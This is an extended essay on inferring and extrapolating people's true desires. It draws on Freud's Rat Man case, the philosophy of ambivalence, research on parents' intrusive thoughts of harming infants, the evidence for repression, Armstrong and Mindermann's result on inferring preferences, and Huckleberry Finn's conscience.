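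There is some reason to think that Lanzer's hatred of his father would have harmed him less if he had acknowledged it. If he had been able to say, "I hate my father for how he treated me, and I don't want him to come to any harm," he would have rejected the wish to harm his father without hiding his anger from himself. He could then have noticed when the anger made him unfair to other people, and asked whether his father deserved it. Repression prevents this because people can't examine feelings they don't recognise.

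Velleman's objection is stronger against a more thorough kind of rejection. Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) takes Frankfurt's wholeheartedness to mean that the considerations on the rejected side no longer count for the person. If Lanzer had rejected his hatred in this way, he would have given no weight to any grievance behind it. He might have known that he hated his father and still dismissed the question of whether his father had wronged him, which would have left the hatred almost as isolated as before.

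One can choose a side without going this far. Gunnarsson imagines an undercover FBI agent, based on the film *Donnie Brasco*, who comes to value both his life as an agent and his life in the Mafia. If he chooses the law, he can stop caring about everything he valued in the criminal life, or he can still regard some of it as a loss. Gunnarsson calls the latter *residual ambivalence* and says Velleman defends it. The agent could also look for a compromise between the two lives, or pursue each independently and stop comparing them. Gunnarsson defends living both lives while still trying to decide between them, which he thinks is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself. Lanzer did not need to do anything so drastic. He could have resolved to honour his father's memory and still taken his own anger seriously.

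Part of the disagreement comes from the word "ambivalence". For Gunnarsson, people are ambivalent only if both options matter fundamentally to them and they can't reach an overall judgment, so an unwanted desire is not enough. Nothing in the case suggests that Lanzer was undecided in this sense about whether his father should come to harm, though he had opposing feelings, at least according to Freud. Someone with opposing feelings can be fully resolved about what to do, and Frankfurt accepts that a wholehearted person may still face inner opposition. Velleman's advice to accept the hatred is therefore compatible with Frankfurt's advice to take a firm side, provided that Velleman's advice concerns what Lanzer admits he feels and Frankfurt's concerns what he is prepared to act on.

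Frankfurt narrowed the gap further in his reply to Watson in *The Contours of Agency*, the volume in which Velleman's essay first appeared. According to Holton, the reply separates identification from endorsement. A person identifies with a desire by accepting it, which doesn't require approving of it or thinking it important. On this version of the theory, Lanzer could identify with his hatred and still think it was bad.

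This answers part of the objection, because the theory no longer requires people to disown whatever they disapprove of. But it makes the idea of an outlawed desire harder to understand. If identifying with a hatred only means accepting that one has it, then refusing to identify with a hatred one knows about looks like refusing to admit a fact. Perhaps the person who outlaws a hatred admits that it is his but denies it any authority over his actions. It would then be misleading to call the hatred external to him.

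Some relationships may even require a person to keep both feelings. Lippitt (2015) argues in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* that an important kind of forgiveness contains an ambivalence that accounts based on wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. This is plausible when a son forgives his father for a real wrong. He gives up his hostility but may still think he was right to resent what his father did. If he disowned the resentment, it would be unclear what he was forgiving.

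### The appeal of an undivided self

Velleman also suspects that wholeheartedness attracts people because they are afraid of their own feelings. They would like their love to be so much a part of their nature that hatred could never threaten it, and the self to have a boundary so that they could put troublesome feelings outside it. If he is right, Frankfurt's theory may appeal to its readers for the same reason that Lanzer disowned his hatred.

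Velleman explains the defence using the ordinary meaning of "identification". We identify with other people by spontaneously imagining that we are them, as when we watch a jogger drink and imagine the cool water in our own throats. He thinks that people can also do this with a part of themselves. Jean-Paul Sartre described a café waiter who plays at being nothing but a waiter. Someone afraid of hating his parents can likewise imagine that he is nothing but his love for them. Velleman calls this self-deception. He doesn't think that Frankfurt used "identification" in this sense, but he suspects that this sense influences how people read Frankfurt.

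Velleman concedes that wanting a theory to be true doesn't make it false. His suspicion matters because he finds no good argument for the theory. By the 1990s, Frankfurt held that some concerns are essential to a person, meaning that he can't help having and endorsing them. If he lost one, he would no longer be the same person. Frankfurt's example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice either his daughter or his army's expedition. Frankfurt says that whichever Agamemnon betrays, the man he was in a sense no longer exists. Velleman replies that Agamemnon must survive the sacrifice of his daughter, because his wife murders him for it at the end of the legend.

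One could also raise this suspicion about Velleman's view. Accepting one's ambivalence can be comfortable because it may spare one from having to change. A man who says for years that he has mixed feelings about hitting his children is not dealing with his anger better than one who resolves to stop. People can be drawn to an ideal of unity out of fear or to an ideal of complexity out of laziness, but these motives don't settle which ideal is better.

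Velleman himself thinks that a person has no inner core to be true to. He treats "self" as a word for reflexivity, the relation someone has to himself when he thinks of himself as "I". But people have pictures of themselves, in which some motives are central. He gives the example of fundamentalist Christian students who find a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that they would be justified in resisting a change of mind to preserve themselves. Velleman thinks that they would still be themselves after changing their minds, but would temporarily lose their grasp of who they were. He thinks this justifies some resistance, but much less than a threat to the self would.

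By the same reasoning, Lanzer had less to fear from recognising his hatred than he supposed. If he thought of himself as a devoted son, recognising it would have upset his self-image, but he would still have existed and still have loved his father. Velleman holds that a person acts autonomously when his understanding is part of what moves him, so Lanzer could govern himself better by understanding his hatred than by pretending it belonged to someone else.

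### How far to trust Freud

All this assumes that Lanzer did hate his father, and we depend heavily on Freud for that. This is the only one of Freud's cases for which his working notes survive, and Künstlicher found that he had rearranged and omitted material in the published account. There, Freud reports in the first session that Lanzer's father had been dead for many years. In his notes for that session, he wrote only that the father was dead and asked when he had died. He learned the answer in the next session and moved it to the first to make the story read better. He also left out his early conclusion that Lanzer was homosexual, which he had based largely on Lanzer's use of a governess's masculine-sounding surname.

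A more serious problem than these modest changes is that Freud already had a theory of obsessional neurosis and, as Künstlicher stresses, needed a convincing success to show the public. He also pressed his patient hard. When Lanzer got up from the sofa and begged not to have to describe the rat punishment, Freud insisted, and finally supplied the missing words himself. Lanzer became dazed and called him "captain".

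Künstlicher says that Freud brought the father into the rat fantasy, when Lanzer had mentioned only the lady. If so, Freud may have invented the hatred. But the published case contradicts Künstlicher. Lanzer had already named his father at the first consultation as someone he feared for, and soon after mentioning the lady, he admits that he had the same thought about his father. Freud edited this text, so it can't prove what happened in the room.

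Lanzer's mother also recalled that, as a small boy, he had flown into a rage while his father was beating him and, knowing no swear words, had shouted the names of household objects at him. Although the story is good evidence that Lanzer was once furious with his father, it does little to show that he still hated him some twenty-five years later.

Freud relied mainly on interpretation to argue that Lanzer had a lasting hatred of his father. He inferred from Lanzer's guilt that a hidden wish must justify it, but the guilt may simply have been excessive, as Lanzer's friend believed. An interpreter who can explain away every denial can't learn from one that he is mistaken. Many clinicians today would consider whether Lanzer's thoughts of harm were intrusive thoughts, which need not express a wish.

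The outcome doesn't settle the matter either. Freud wrote that the treatment had completely restored his patient. The encyclopedia entry *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)* says the analysis "allegedly" lasted a little over eleven months and ended in a complete cure. In October 1909, soon after finishing the case history, Freud admitted to Carl Jung that Lanzer was still having problems. Lanzer died in the First World War, before later researchers could interview him.

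The case is therefore weak evidence that disowning a hatred makes people ill. It still shows how someone could disown a hatred, and the philosophical question remains for anyone who really has one.

### Including a hatred in someone's volition

Suppose that a man much like Lanzer does hate his father, and that designers want to extrapolate his will. Yudkowsky's filter question, applied to this hatred, could be about whether the man wants it satisfied or about whether he should still have it when the extrapolation begins. He would presumably refuse to have it satisfied. If the designers took this as a reason to delete the hatred at the start, they would extrapolate the will of the man Lanzer pretended to be, who feels only love for his father.

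The deletion could also make the extrapolation less accurate. Suppose the father cheated the man's sister out of an inheritance, and only the man's anger has ever made him doubt his father's version of events. Without that anger, his extrapolated self might never investigate, and might wish to honour the father at the sister's expense. Keeping it would give him a reason to find out what happened, and he would then have considered what his father did, whether he ended up more angry or less.

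Even if the extrapolation keeps the man's hatred, that gives nobody a reason to satisfy it. He can accept that he hates his father and still not want his father hurt. After longer thought, he might want an apology, or only to stop pretending at family dinners. Lanzer's father had already died and could no longer be harmed. If accepting his hatred would have helped Lanzer, it could not have done so by satisfying it.

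Velleman's suspicion also applies to Fred's hope to be free of hatred, since Fred is wishing for a self with nothing ugly in it. He may have this hope out of fear, and it may deepen over the years because the fear does. To find out, one would have to let him admit his hatred and think about Steve with that hatred in mind, then ask whether he still wanted to be rid of it. Telling him that he hates Steve isn't enough, since people can accept a fact about themselves and still distance themselves from it. If he still wanted to lose the hatred after facing it, there would be little reason to dismiss his wish as a defence.

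According to Künstlicher, Freud knew that it would not be satisfactory to put the insight into words himself, and that Lanzer had to discover his hatred of his father on his own. The reason for this is practical as well as therapeutic. If a man comes to believe he hates his father because an expert told him so, he may have understood himself at last, or he may only have become more obedient, and the expert can't easily tell which.

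## Parents troubled by thoughts of harming their child

Nadia is bathing her three-week-old son when it occurs to her that she could hold him under the water. She lifts him out at once. The thought returns the next evening, and within a week she has asked her husband to take over the baths and has moved the kitchen knives to a high shelf. She has never hurt her son and can't remember ever wanting to. But she can't see why a loving mother would think such a thing, and she begins to fear that some part of her wants him dead.

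She is reading her thoughts much as Freud read Lanzer's, as signs of a hostile wish. If she is right, she has a repressed desire to kill, like Fred, and anyone extrapolating her will must decide what to do about it. But she may have no such desire. An *intrusive thought* is an unwanted thought or image that comes to mind unprompted, and it need not express a desire. *Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts of Infant-Related Sexual Harm* (Beck, Sachet and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of new parents have unwanted thoughts about accidents to their baby, and that about half also have unwanted thoughts of harming the baby on purpose.

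### From a passing thought to an obsession

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have recurrent, distressing thoughts, called obsessions, and usually feel driven to do things that relieve the distress or seem to prevent what they fear. The most widely accepted explanations of the disorder are cognitive. They assume that nearly everyone sometimes has unwanted thoughts and that, as Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014) put it in *Part 1—you can run but you can't hide*, these thoughts cause trouble only when people misinterpret them. In a statement that HuffPost (2014) reported, Radomsky gave the example of suddenly thinking of jumping off a balcony. Most people tell themselves the thought was strange or silly, but a person with OCD may worry that it means they are suicidal.

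On this account, Nadia's trouble began when she took her thought as evidence about her character. Since she now believes she may be dangerous, she watches for the thought and tries to push it away. She also avoids bathing her son, which calms her but keeps her from learning that she can do it safely. Pushing the thought away may make it return more often. In *Thought suppression induces intrusion in naturally occurring negative intrusive thoughts*, Salkovskis and Campbell found that suppression could have this effect when they asked some volunteers without a disorder to suppress intrusive thoughts they already had. Each time the thought returns, it seems to Nadia like further proof that she wants to harm her son.

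Some people also believe that thinking of an event makes it more likely, or makes them responsible for preventing it. *Trauma-related obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a review, gives the example of someone on holiday who suddenly thinks that a burglar is breaking into their house. Most people would assume they had locked the door and forget the thought. A few would conclude that the burglary was now bound to happen unless they took extra precautions.

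The cognitive account attributes Nadia's horror to her love for her son, since a parent who didn't mind the idea of drowning a baby would have no reason to be frightened by it. Freud could say she is horrified because the wish is unacceptable to her, so we can't tell from her distress which explanation is right.

### How common the thoughts are

The cognitive account draws heavily on two studies that Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva published in 1978, which Krans, de Bree and Moulds (2015) describe in *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life*. In the first, 99 of 124 non-patients reported having obsessional thoughts, which they generally found easy to dismiss. In the second, experienced clinicians judged whether obsessions had come from patients or non-patients. They were fairly good at recognising the non-patients' obsessions but poor at recognising the patients'. The patients' obsessions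 lasted longer, came more often, were more intense and were harder to accept or dismiss. A later study by Salkovskis and Harrison replicated these results and found that people's discomfort depended on how easily they could dismiss an obsession, not on whether it was a thought or an impulse.

Later writers sometimes took this to mean that patients and everyone else have the same thoughts. Rassin and Muris (2007), in *Abnormal and normal obsessions*, pointed out that Rachman and de Silva had not claimed this. They reanalysed the 1978 data and then gave 11 psychotherapists and 90 psychology students a list of 23 obsessions from patients and 47 from other people. Both the therapists and the students could tell the two kinds apart better than chance, so some obsessions are recognisably abnormal in content. This doesn't support Freud's reading, because an unusual thought may be a symptom of a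 disorder without being a wish.

In 2014, Radomsky and colleagues extended the finding beyond Rachman and de Silva's small sample. They interviewed 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries, and 93.6% reported at least one intrusive thought in the previous three months. Students reported doubts most often and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, least often.

Parents may have had repugnant thoughts that they were unwilling to admit. Beck and colleagues compare five studies of new parents' unwanted thoughts of sexual harm to their baby. In three of them, researchers gave parents a list of typical thoughts and told them that such thoughts are normal, and between 8.2% and 11.6% of parents reported one. In the other two, where researchers did neither, the figures were 3.8% and 4.8%. The reassurance probably made parents more honest, although the list might also have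 led some to report a thought they had barely noticed.

If half of all new parents think of hurting their baby on purpose, Nadia has no reason to consider herself a monster. But half of all parents may really have some hidden hostility towards their babies. Velleman thinks that most people feel some hostility towards parents they love, and a newborn who screams all night gives more cause for it than most parents do. We would learn more by finding out whether the parents who have these thoughts behave differently from those who don't.

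### Whether the thoughts lead to harm

*Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression*, the protocol for the largest study of this question, explains why the answer matters. If the thoughts predict violence, it is right to act to protect the baby. If they are a normal part of having a newborn, watching the mother closely or taking the baby away is unnecessary and may do harm.

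Fairbrother, Collardeau and colleagues (2022) published the main results in *Postpartum Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*. They recruited 763 women across British Columbia, and 388 of them provided data for this part of the research. Interviewers asked about thoughts of harm and symptoms of OCD, and the mothers answered an anonymous questionnaire on how they had treated their babies. Canadian law would normally have required the researchers to report suspected abuse. They got the provincial ministry's approval to collect these answers anonymously because they thought mothers would not otherwise admit to hurting their babies.

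Of the mothers who had thought of harming their baby on purpose, 2.6% reported aggression towards the baby, compared with 3.1% of those who hadn't. Mothers with OCD were also no more likely to report aggression than mothers without it (1.9% against 3.5%).

These percentages come from very small numbers. Of the 340 women in the comparison of mothers with and without the thoughts, only ten reported aggression. Four of those ten (40%) had had the thoughts, compared with about 45% of the mothers who reported no aggression. Learning that a mother has had such thoughts therefore gives no reason to suspect her more than any other mother. But with only ten cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of aggression are 0.9% to 5.8% for mothers with the thoughts and 1.3% to 6.2% for mothers without them. About half of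 the women recruited are also missing from the comparison, and they may have differed from those who stayed. An earlier study of 100 parents, which Beck and colleagues cite, used a much broader measure of harsh parenting and also found almost no difference. Among parents who had the thoughts, 28.2% had behaved harshly, compared with 27.5% of those who didn't.

Beck and colleagues used the same cohort to study unwanted thoughts of sexual harm, which often alarm both parents and professionals more than thoughts of violence. Of 412 parents with complete data up to the first interview after the birth, 25 (6.1%) reported at least one such thought. By the second interview, 38 parents (9.2%) had. Only one parent in the study reported touching their baby in a sexual way, and that parent had reported no such thoughts. The researchers found no association between the thoughts and the behaviour, but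 they could hardly have found one with a single case. Even if that parent had been among the 38, the overlap would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Beck and colleagues rightly ask for a larger study.

All this research compares thoughts with acts. It shows that Nadia's thought is a poor reason to expect her to hurt her son, which matters more to her, and to anyone deciding whether he is safe, than whether she has a hidden wish to harm him. The studies can't rule out such a wish, because a parent might have one and never act on it, while another might shake a baby out of exhaustion without wishing it any harm.

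The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* considers the risk low when the thoughts distress a mother who has no intent or desire to harm her child. It distinguishes this from cases where the mother says she intends to harm the baby or isn't distressed by the thoughts, and it links real danger mainly to postpartum psychosis and to suicidal mothers. It advises clinicians to assess the thoughts fully before calling child protection. Fairbrother told Medical Xpress (2022) that she knew of people with postpartum OCD who had lost custody of a child because nobody understood the condition.

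A social worker may protect a baby without consulting anyone's extrapolated will, just as a friend may hide Fred's ammunition. But Fred had decided to kill Steve, whereas Nadia has not decided to harm her son. A social worker who removed him because of her thoughts alone would harm them both on very little evidence.

Velleman's advice to accept one's hostility could also mislead Nadia, because he was writing about people who really do hate someone they love. If she "accepted" that she wanted to drown her son, she would only be adopting the interpretation that frightens her. She should accept that she has the thought. If she is also furious with her son for keeping her awake, she can accept that too, but her anger wouldn't mean that she wants him dead.

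### The case for hidden desires

Even if Nadia has no hidden wish, other people may. *The unified theory of repression* (Erdelyi, 2006) recounts an early case of Freud's, about a woman who had trouble breast-feeding her baby. Freud thought that she wanted to feed the child but was also reluctant to, and that she kept her reluctance out of her awareness because it would have been painful to her. She was astonished that she could not do it despite being so determined. Her case gave Freud a better reason to suspect a hidden desire than Nadia's would, because the woman's behaviour seemed to conflict with what she said she wanted. But women can also have trouble breast-feeding for physical reasons, and Freud was again relying on interpretation.

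The psychologist David Holmes reviewed decades of laboratory experiments on repression in 1974 and 1990, and suggested giving up the idea because they had not confirmed it. Gleaves (1996), in *Evidence for "Repression"*, notes that Holmes thought other mechanisms explained the results better, and that the people who ran the experiments mostly disagreed with him. Erdelyi objects that Holmes counted only unconscious processes as repression, but none of the experiments he reviewed had tried to establish that the process was unconscious. If Erdelyi is right, the experiments could not have confirmed repression in Holmes's sense, so their failure to do so is weak evidence against it.

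Erdelyi's defence of repression depends on defining it broadly. He argues that Freud used "repression" and "suppression" interchangeably, and that Freud's daughter Anna later insisted that repression had to be unconscious. If deliberately avoiding a thought counts as repression, Erdelyi writes, then "everybody believes in repression". This is true, but it shows only that people can avoid thinking about a desire they know they have. A man who changes the subject whenever someone mentions divorce may know that he wants one. Fred doesn't know about the desire that Yudkowsky gives him, and Erdelyi offers less support for repression of that kind. He cites a 1998 review of tests for psychological defences, in which Davidson and MacGregor found that none could establish that a defence was unconscious.

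Much of the evidence also concerns memories. Psychologists have long argued over whether people can lose all memory of childhood abuse and recover it accurately years later. Gleaves believes they sometimes can, and says his opponents cite Holmes out of context, since Holmes's review did not deal with memory loss after trauma. Whoever is right, repressed memories differ from repressed desires. Someone can remember everything about her childhood without realising that she wants to leave home, and forgetting a terrible event need not give a person any hidden desire. A memory is also easier to check, because records or witnesses may show whether the event happened, while nobody else can witness a desire.

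In the best-known attempt to detect a hidden desire directly, Adams, Wright and Lohr (1996, *Is Homophobia Associated With Homosexual Arousal?*) studied men who described themselves as exclusively heterosexual. They used a questionnaire to class 35 of the men as homophobic and 29 as not. They showed both groups sexually explicit videos and measured changes in the circumference of the penis. Both groups responded to videos of heterosexual and lesbian sex, but only the homophobic men responded to videos of sex between men. The researchers concluded that homophobia is apparently associated with homosexual arousal that the man "is either unaware of or denies".

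A man who is unaware of his arousal may have a repressed desire, but one who knows about it and denies it to a researcher is keeping a secret. The experiment can't distinguish the two. It also may not have measured desire at all. Adams and colleagues point out that anxiety can increase sexual arousal, so the videos may have aroused the homophobic men by making them anxious. They leave this question to later research. Hostility to gay people also doesn't need a sexual explanation. University of Arkansas' *Disgust, Not Fear, Drives Homophobia, Say UA Psychologists* describes an alternative, that such hostility is a kind of disgust people learn from those around them and has more in common with racism than with a phobia.

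In *Most Homophobes are Gay*, the British gay rights group OutRage! went much further than the data. It claimed that 80% of homophobic men have secret homosexual feelings, and invited 20 members of parliament to take the test. Even if the experiment had measured desire perfectly, a result from 35 volunteers would be weak evidence about any particular politician.

A 2016 follow-up study found some further support, according to Brain Blogger's *New Evidence of Homophobes’ Secret Attraction for Men* (2016). The article suggests that the study may have missed some men because they were good at managing stress and masking their attraction. That is possible, but researchers who reason this way can explain away any negative result, as Freud could explain away Lanzer's denials. The article sensibly calls for larger studies that combine genital and other measures of sexual interest with measures of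 stress.

Psychologists also use *implicit measures*, which are meant to detect attitudes without asking people about them. In a typical test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and the experimenter infers from their speed which ideas they associate. Erdelyi says that material people can't consciously access often emerges indirectly in ways like this. But scores on such tests tend to predict behaviour only modestly, and an association is not a desire. Nadia has spent weeks thinking about her son and drowning together. A fast response to that pair could reflect fear as easily as a wish, and so could her avoidance of the bath.

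A test of this kind would be more convincing if it predicted something that the person's acknowledged desires did not. Suppose Ruth, who denies wanting to leave the family shop, responds unusually quickly to words about leaving. If people who responded as she did often left within a few years and were glad they had, that would be some evidence of a hidden desire. Even then, the wish to leave might have developed after the test.

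### Two explanations of one man's behaviour

Owen often loses his temper. In arguments he goes red, shouts and clenches his fists, but he has never hit anyone. Everything he has done so far fits two explanations. He may want peace and be prone to anger, or he may want to hurt people and be too inhibited to do it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observing a person's behaviour is enough on its own to determine what the person wants. They represent what a person wants by a *reward function*, R, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases and failures of reasoning. The result is a *policy*, π = p(R), which specifies what the person would do in every situation.

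For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can produce π regardless of what R is. So if we assume nothing about how well Owen turns his wants into actions, his actions are consistent with his wanting anything at all.

Further observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Suppose we learn that Owen would hit someone if he were very drunk. On the first explanation, drink makes him act against his desire for peace. On the second, it removes the inhibition that had stopped him from doing what he wanted. His apology the next morning could come from real regret or from the returning inhibition.

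People usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe a planner and reward function together. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Owen wants nothing, and his planner produces his behaviour anyway.
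- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid doing exactly what he does at every moment, and is perfectly irrational.

Once we have described what Owen does, each of these explanations takes very little extra to state. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because applying its planner to its reward function produces that behaviour.

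Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Let −R be the reward function that reverses all of a person's wants, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its reverse. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, since the two reversals cancel. If Owen wants peace and pursues it imperfectly, the same behaviour fits an Owen who wants the opposite and pursues it in reverse. The second explanation takes only a few more symbols to state. The inhibited Owen resembles this reversed Owen but is more familiar, since the reversed Owen would have to frustrate his own wants far more thoroughly than any ordinary inhibition does.

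How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify each of a person's biases exactly. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may give different answers when questions come in a different order.

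An assistant that must act for Owen without knowing anything about how he reasons could serve him badly. Its *regret* is how much worse Owen does, by his own reward function, than he would have done under the best course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, Owen could have wants that would make its regret at least half the largest possible.

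We may still be able to know what Owen wants. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, called *normative assumptions*, about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, most of us assume that an action someone soon regrets is more likely to be a lapse than a sign of what they really want, though someone who thought as Freud did might often assume the reverse.

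Nadia's behaviour allows the same disagreement. She may have moved the knives because she loves her son and fears she could hurt him without meaning to, or because she wants to kill him and is holding herself back. By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, the second explanation may be no more complicated than the first, so complexity may not be a good reason to reject it. A better reason is that parents generally want their children to live, and Nadia sincerely says she does. She can reasonably rely on both facts, but she would still be making an assumption about what people like her want that no record of her behaviour could have supplied by itself.

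### Looking inside a mind

Behaviour doesn't settle the question, but examining how the mind produces it might. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with four tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards will probably beat his. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are opposites.

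If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could tell the two versions of Alice apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. In practice, we might also watch how she plays when she knows what Bob holds, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies on the assumptions we normally make about people.

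They add that the procedure reveals Alice's goal only if its parts mean what their labels suggest, so the part labelled as her chance of winning must really represent that chance. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so Yudkowsky's observer, who looks into Fred's mind and finds hatred, must already have worked out what the parts of that mind represent.

This problem would be particularly hard to solve for Nadia. To keep her son from drowning, she has to be able to think of him drowning. A scan that found this idea active in her brain whenever she ran a bath would not show whether her mind was treating it as a goal or as a danger. To tell, an observer would have to know what the idea led her to do. It would be working as a warning if it led her to check the water, hold him more firmly and calm down once he was dry, and as a goal if it led her to look for times when nobody else was at home. Such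 effects could reveal a hidden desire, and they would be much better evidence than her horror or her reaction times. The observer would still need to separate the effects of the idea from the effects of her fear of it.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes stronger assumptions about artificial agents, namely that a system is competent and chooses what it believes is best. One can then infer something from its behaviour about what it would do in new situations, but often not enough to predict its choice. In one example, a medical system that has learned the effects of two treatments must choose between them for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system could have either of two models of the disease that fit everything it has done, and these models favour opposite treatments. Bellot and colleagues also prove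 that one cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful a system believes its decisions to be.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that many reward functions can explain the same choices, so researchers need either further assumptions or observations from several environments to narrow them down. Observing more environments helps when we know that a person chooses well, but it doesn't help with Owen because we don't know how well he acts on his wants.

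*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to get what it wants. If an observer assumes only that the agent's mistakes eventually become negligible on average, the observer can learn which action the agent likes best in each situation, but nothing general about how it ranks the rest. If the observer also assumes that the agent chooses better options more often according to a precise formula, the observer can estimate the whole reward function. The paper acknowledges that people don't reason as the formula requires. Even the weaker assumption would rule out the second explanation in Owen's case before the observer had watched him, because a man who keeps getting better at satisfying his wants cannot stay inhibited forever.

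Anyone extrapolating Nadia's will has to make some assumption of this kind. If they assume that a recurring thought of harm expresses a desire, they will ask whether she wants that desire included in her volition. She will say no, and they will remove a desire she may never have had. They may also leave her fear in place. An extrapolated Nadia who still believed herself dangerous might wish to live apart from her son, and the extrapolation would have made her mistake permanent.

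If the cognitive account is right, she is more like Fred with the two boxes than Fred with the hidden wish to kill. She has asked her husband to take over the baths because she believes something false about herself. If she knew how common such thoughts are and how little they predict, she would presumably want to bathe her son again. A friend can tell her this in a few minutes, and she may well agree, so her volition is not distant in Yudkowsky's sense. She may still be frightened at the next bath and ask for the same reassurance. Seeking reassurance is one way people with obsessions try to relieve their distress, so she may have to bathe him while she is still afraid.

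## Huckleberry Finn, whose stated morality was worse than his feelings

Fred, who wants to kill Steve, and Nadia, who fears she might drown her son, both disapprove of what they wish for or fear, and few people would want to overrule them. But always siding with a divided person's stated moral belief would be a terrible rule for Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck comes from rural Missouri, where people regard slaves as property, and he believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson.

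Huck and Jim are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft, looking for the town of Cairo, where Jim will be free. As they get close, Huck starts to feel guilty about helping Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck and even tried to teach him to read. Then Jim says he will save up to buy his wife, and the two of them will work to buy their children. If the children's owner won't sell, they will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is horrified, because the children belong to a man who never did him any harm. He resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

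As Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and the only one he has now. Two armed men looking for runaways stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't, and says the man is white. When they decide to look for themselves, he begs so hard for their help that they conclude his family has smallpox, and they give him forty dollars and keep away. Huck thinks he has done wrong out of weakness. He then thinks that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to do whatever comes handiest from now on.

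The conflict returns later in the book, after a swindler travelling with them sells Jim for forty dollars. Huck takes this as a sign that Providence has been watching his wickedness. He tries to pray to become a better boy, but the words won't come, because he knows he doesn't mean to give Jim up. So he writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life. Before trying again to pray, he thinks back over the journey. He remembers Jim standing Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could sleep, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. He can't think of anything to harden him against Jim. "All right, then, I'll GO to hell," he says, and tears up the letter. According to Oxford University Press' *Being true to your true self* (2015), he is rejecting his upbringing, his conscience and, he thinks, eternal happiness.

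If a person's stated moral beliefs should override his feelings, then anyone who wanted to help Huck would write the letter again and post it. Jim's freedom is reason enough not to. But Yudkowsky set aside his own ethics to ask whether killing Steve would help Fred, and if we set Jim aside in the same way, it is still hard to see how posting the letter would help Huck.

### Sympathy and bad principles

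In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) describes Huck's conflict as one between sympathy and a bad morality. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he admits that he can't prove his own are better. He uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness. It may lead a person to think he ought to help, but it is not itself a judgment about what he ought to do.

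Bennett relies mainly on the scene near Cairo, and argues that all the reasons in it favor Huck's conscience. Huck can explain what is wrong with helping Jim: he could have told somebody, and Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve it. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck just feels sick and loses his resolve, without considering the claims of friendship. A short reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), points out that on this view a victory of sympathy over morality is also a victory of irrationality over reason, even when it is a good thing.

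Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps. Bennett argues that Himmler too had a morality, since he sincerely accepted his principles, and that Himmler found them hard to live up to. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and had remained "decent fellows". He wanted them neither to become heartless nor to break down. He told his doctor that the killing would be a great burden for him. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to a division in Himmler's mind.

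If people should follow their stated moral beliefs, Himmler was right to override his sympathy and Huck was weak to give in to his. A rule that sympathy should win would give the right answer for both of them, but the wrong answer in other cases. Bennett gives the example of a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. She would be wrong to give in to her feelings. Other people have too little sympathy to guide them. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards held that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice at the sight of it. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's and finds little sign that Edwards felt any conflict about it, so Edwards's feelings might never have corrected his principles.

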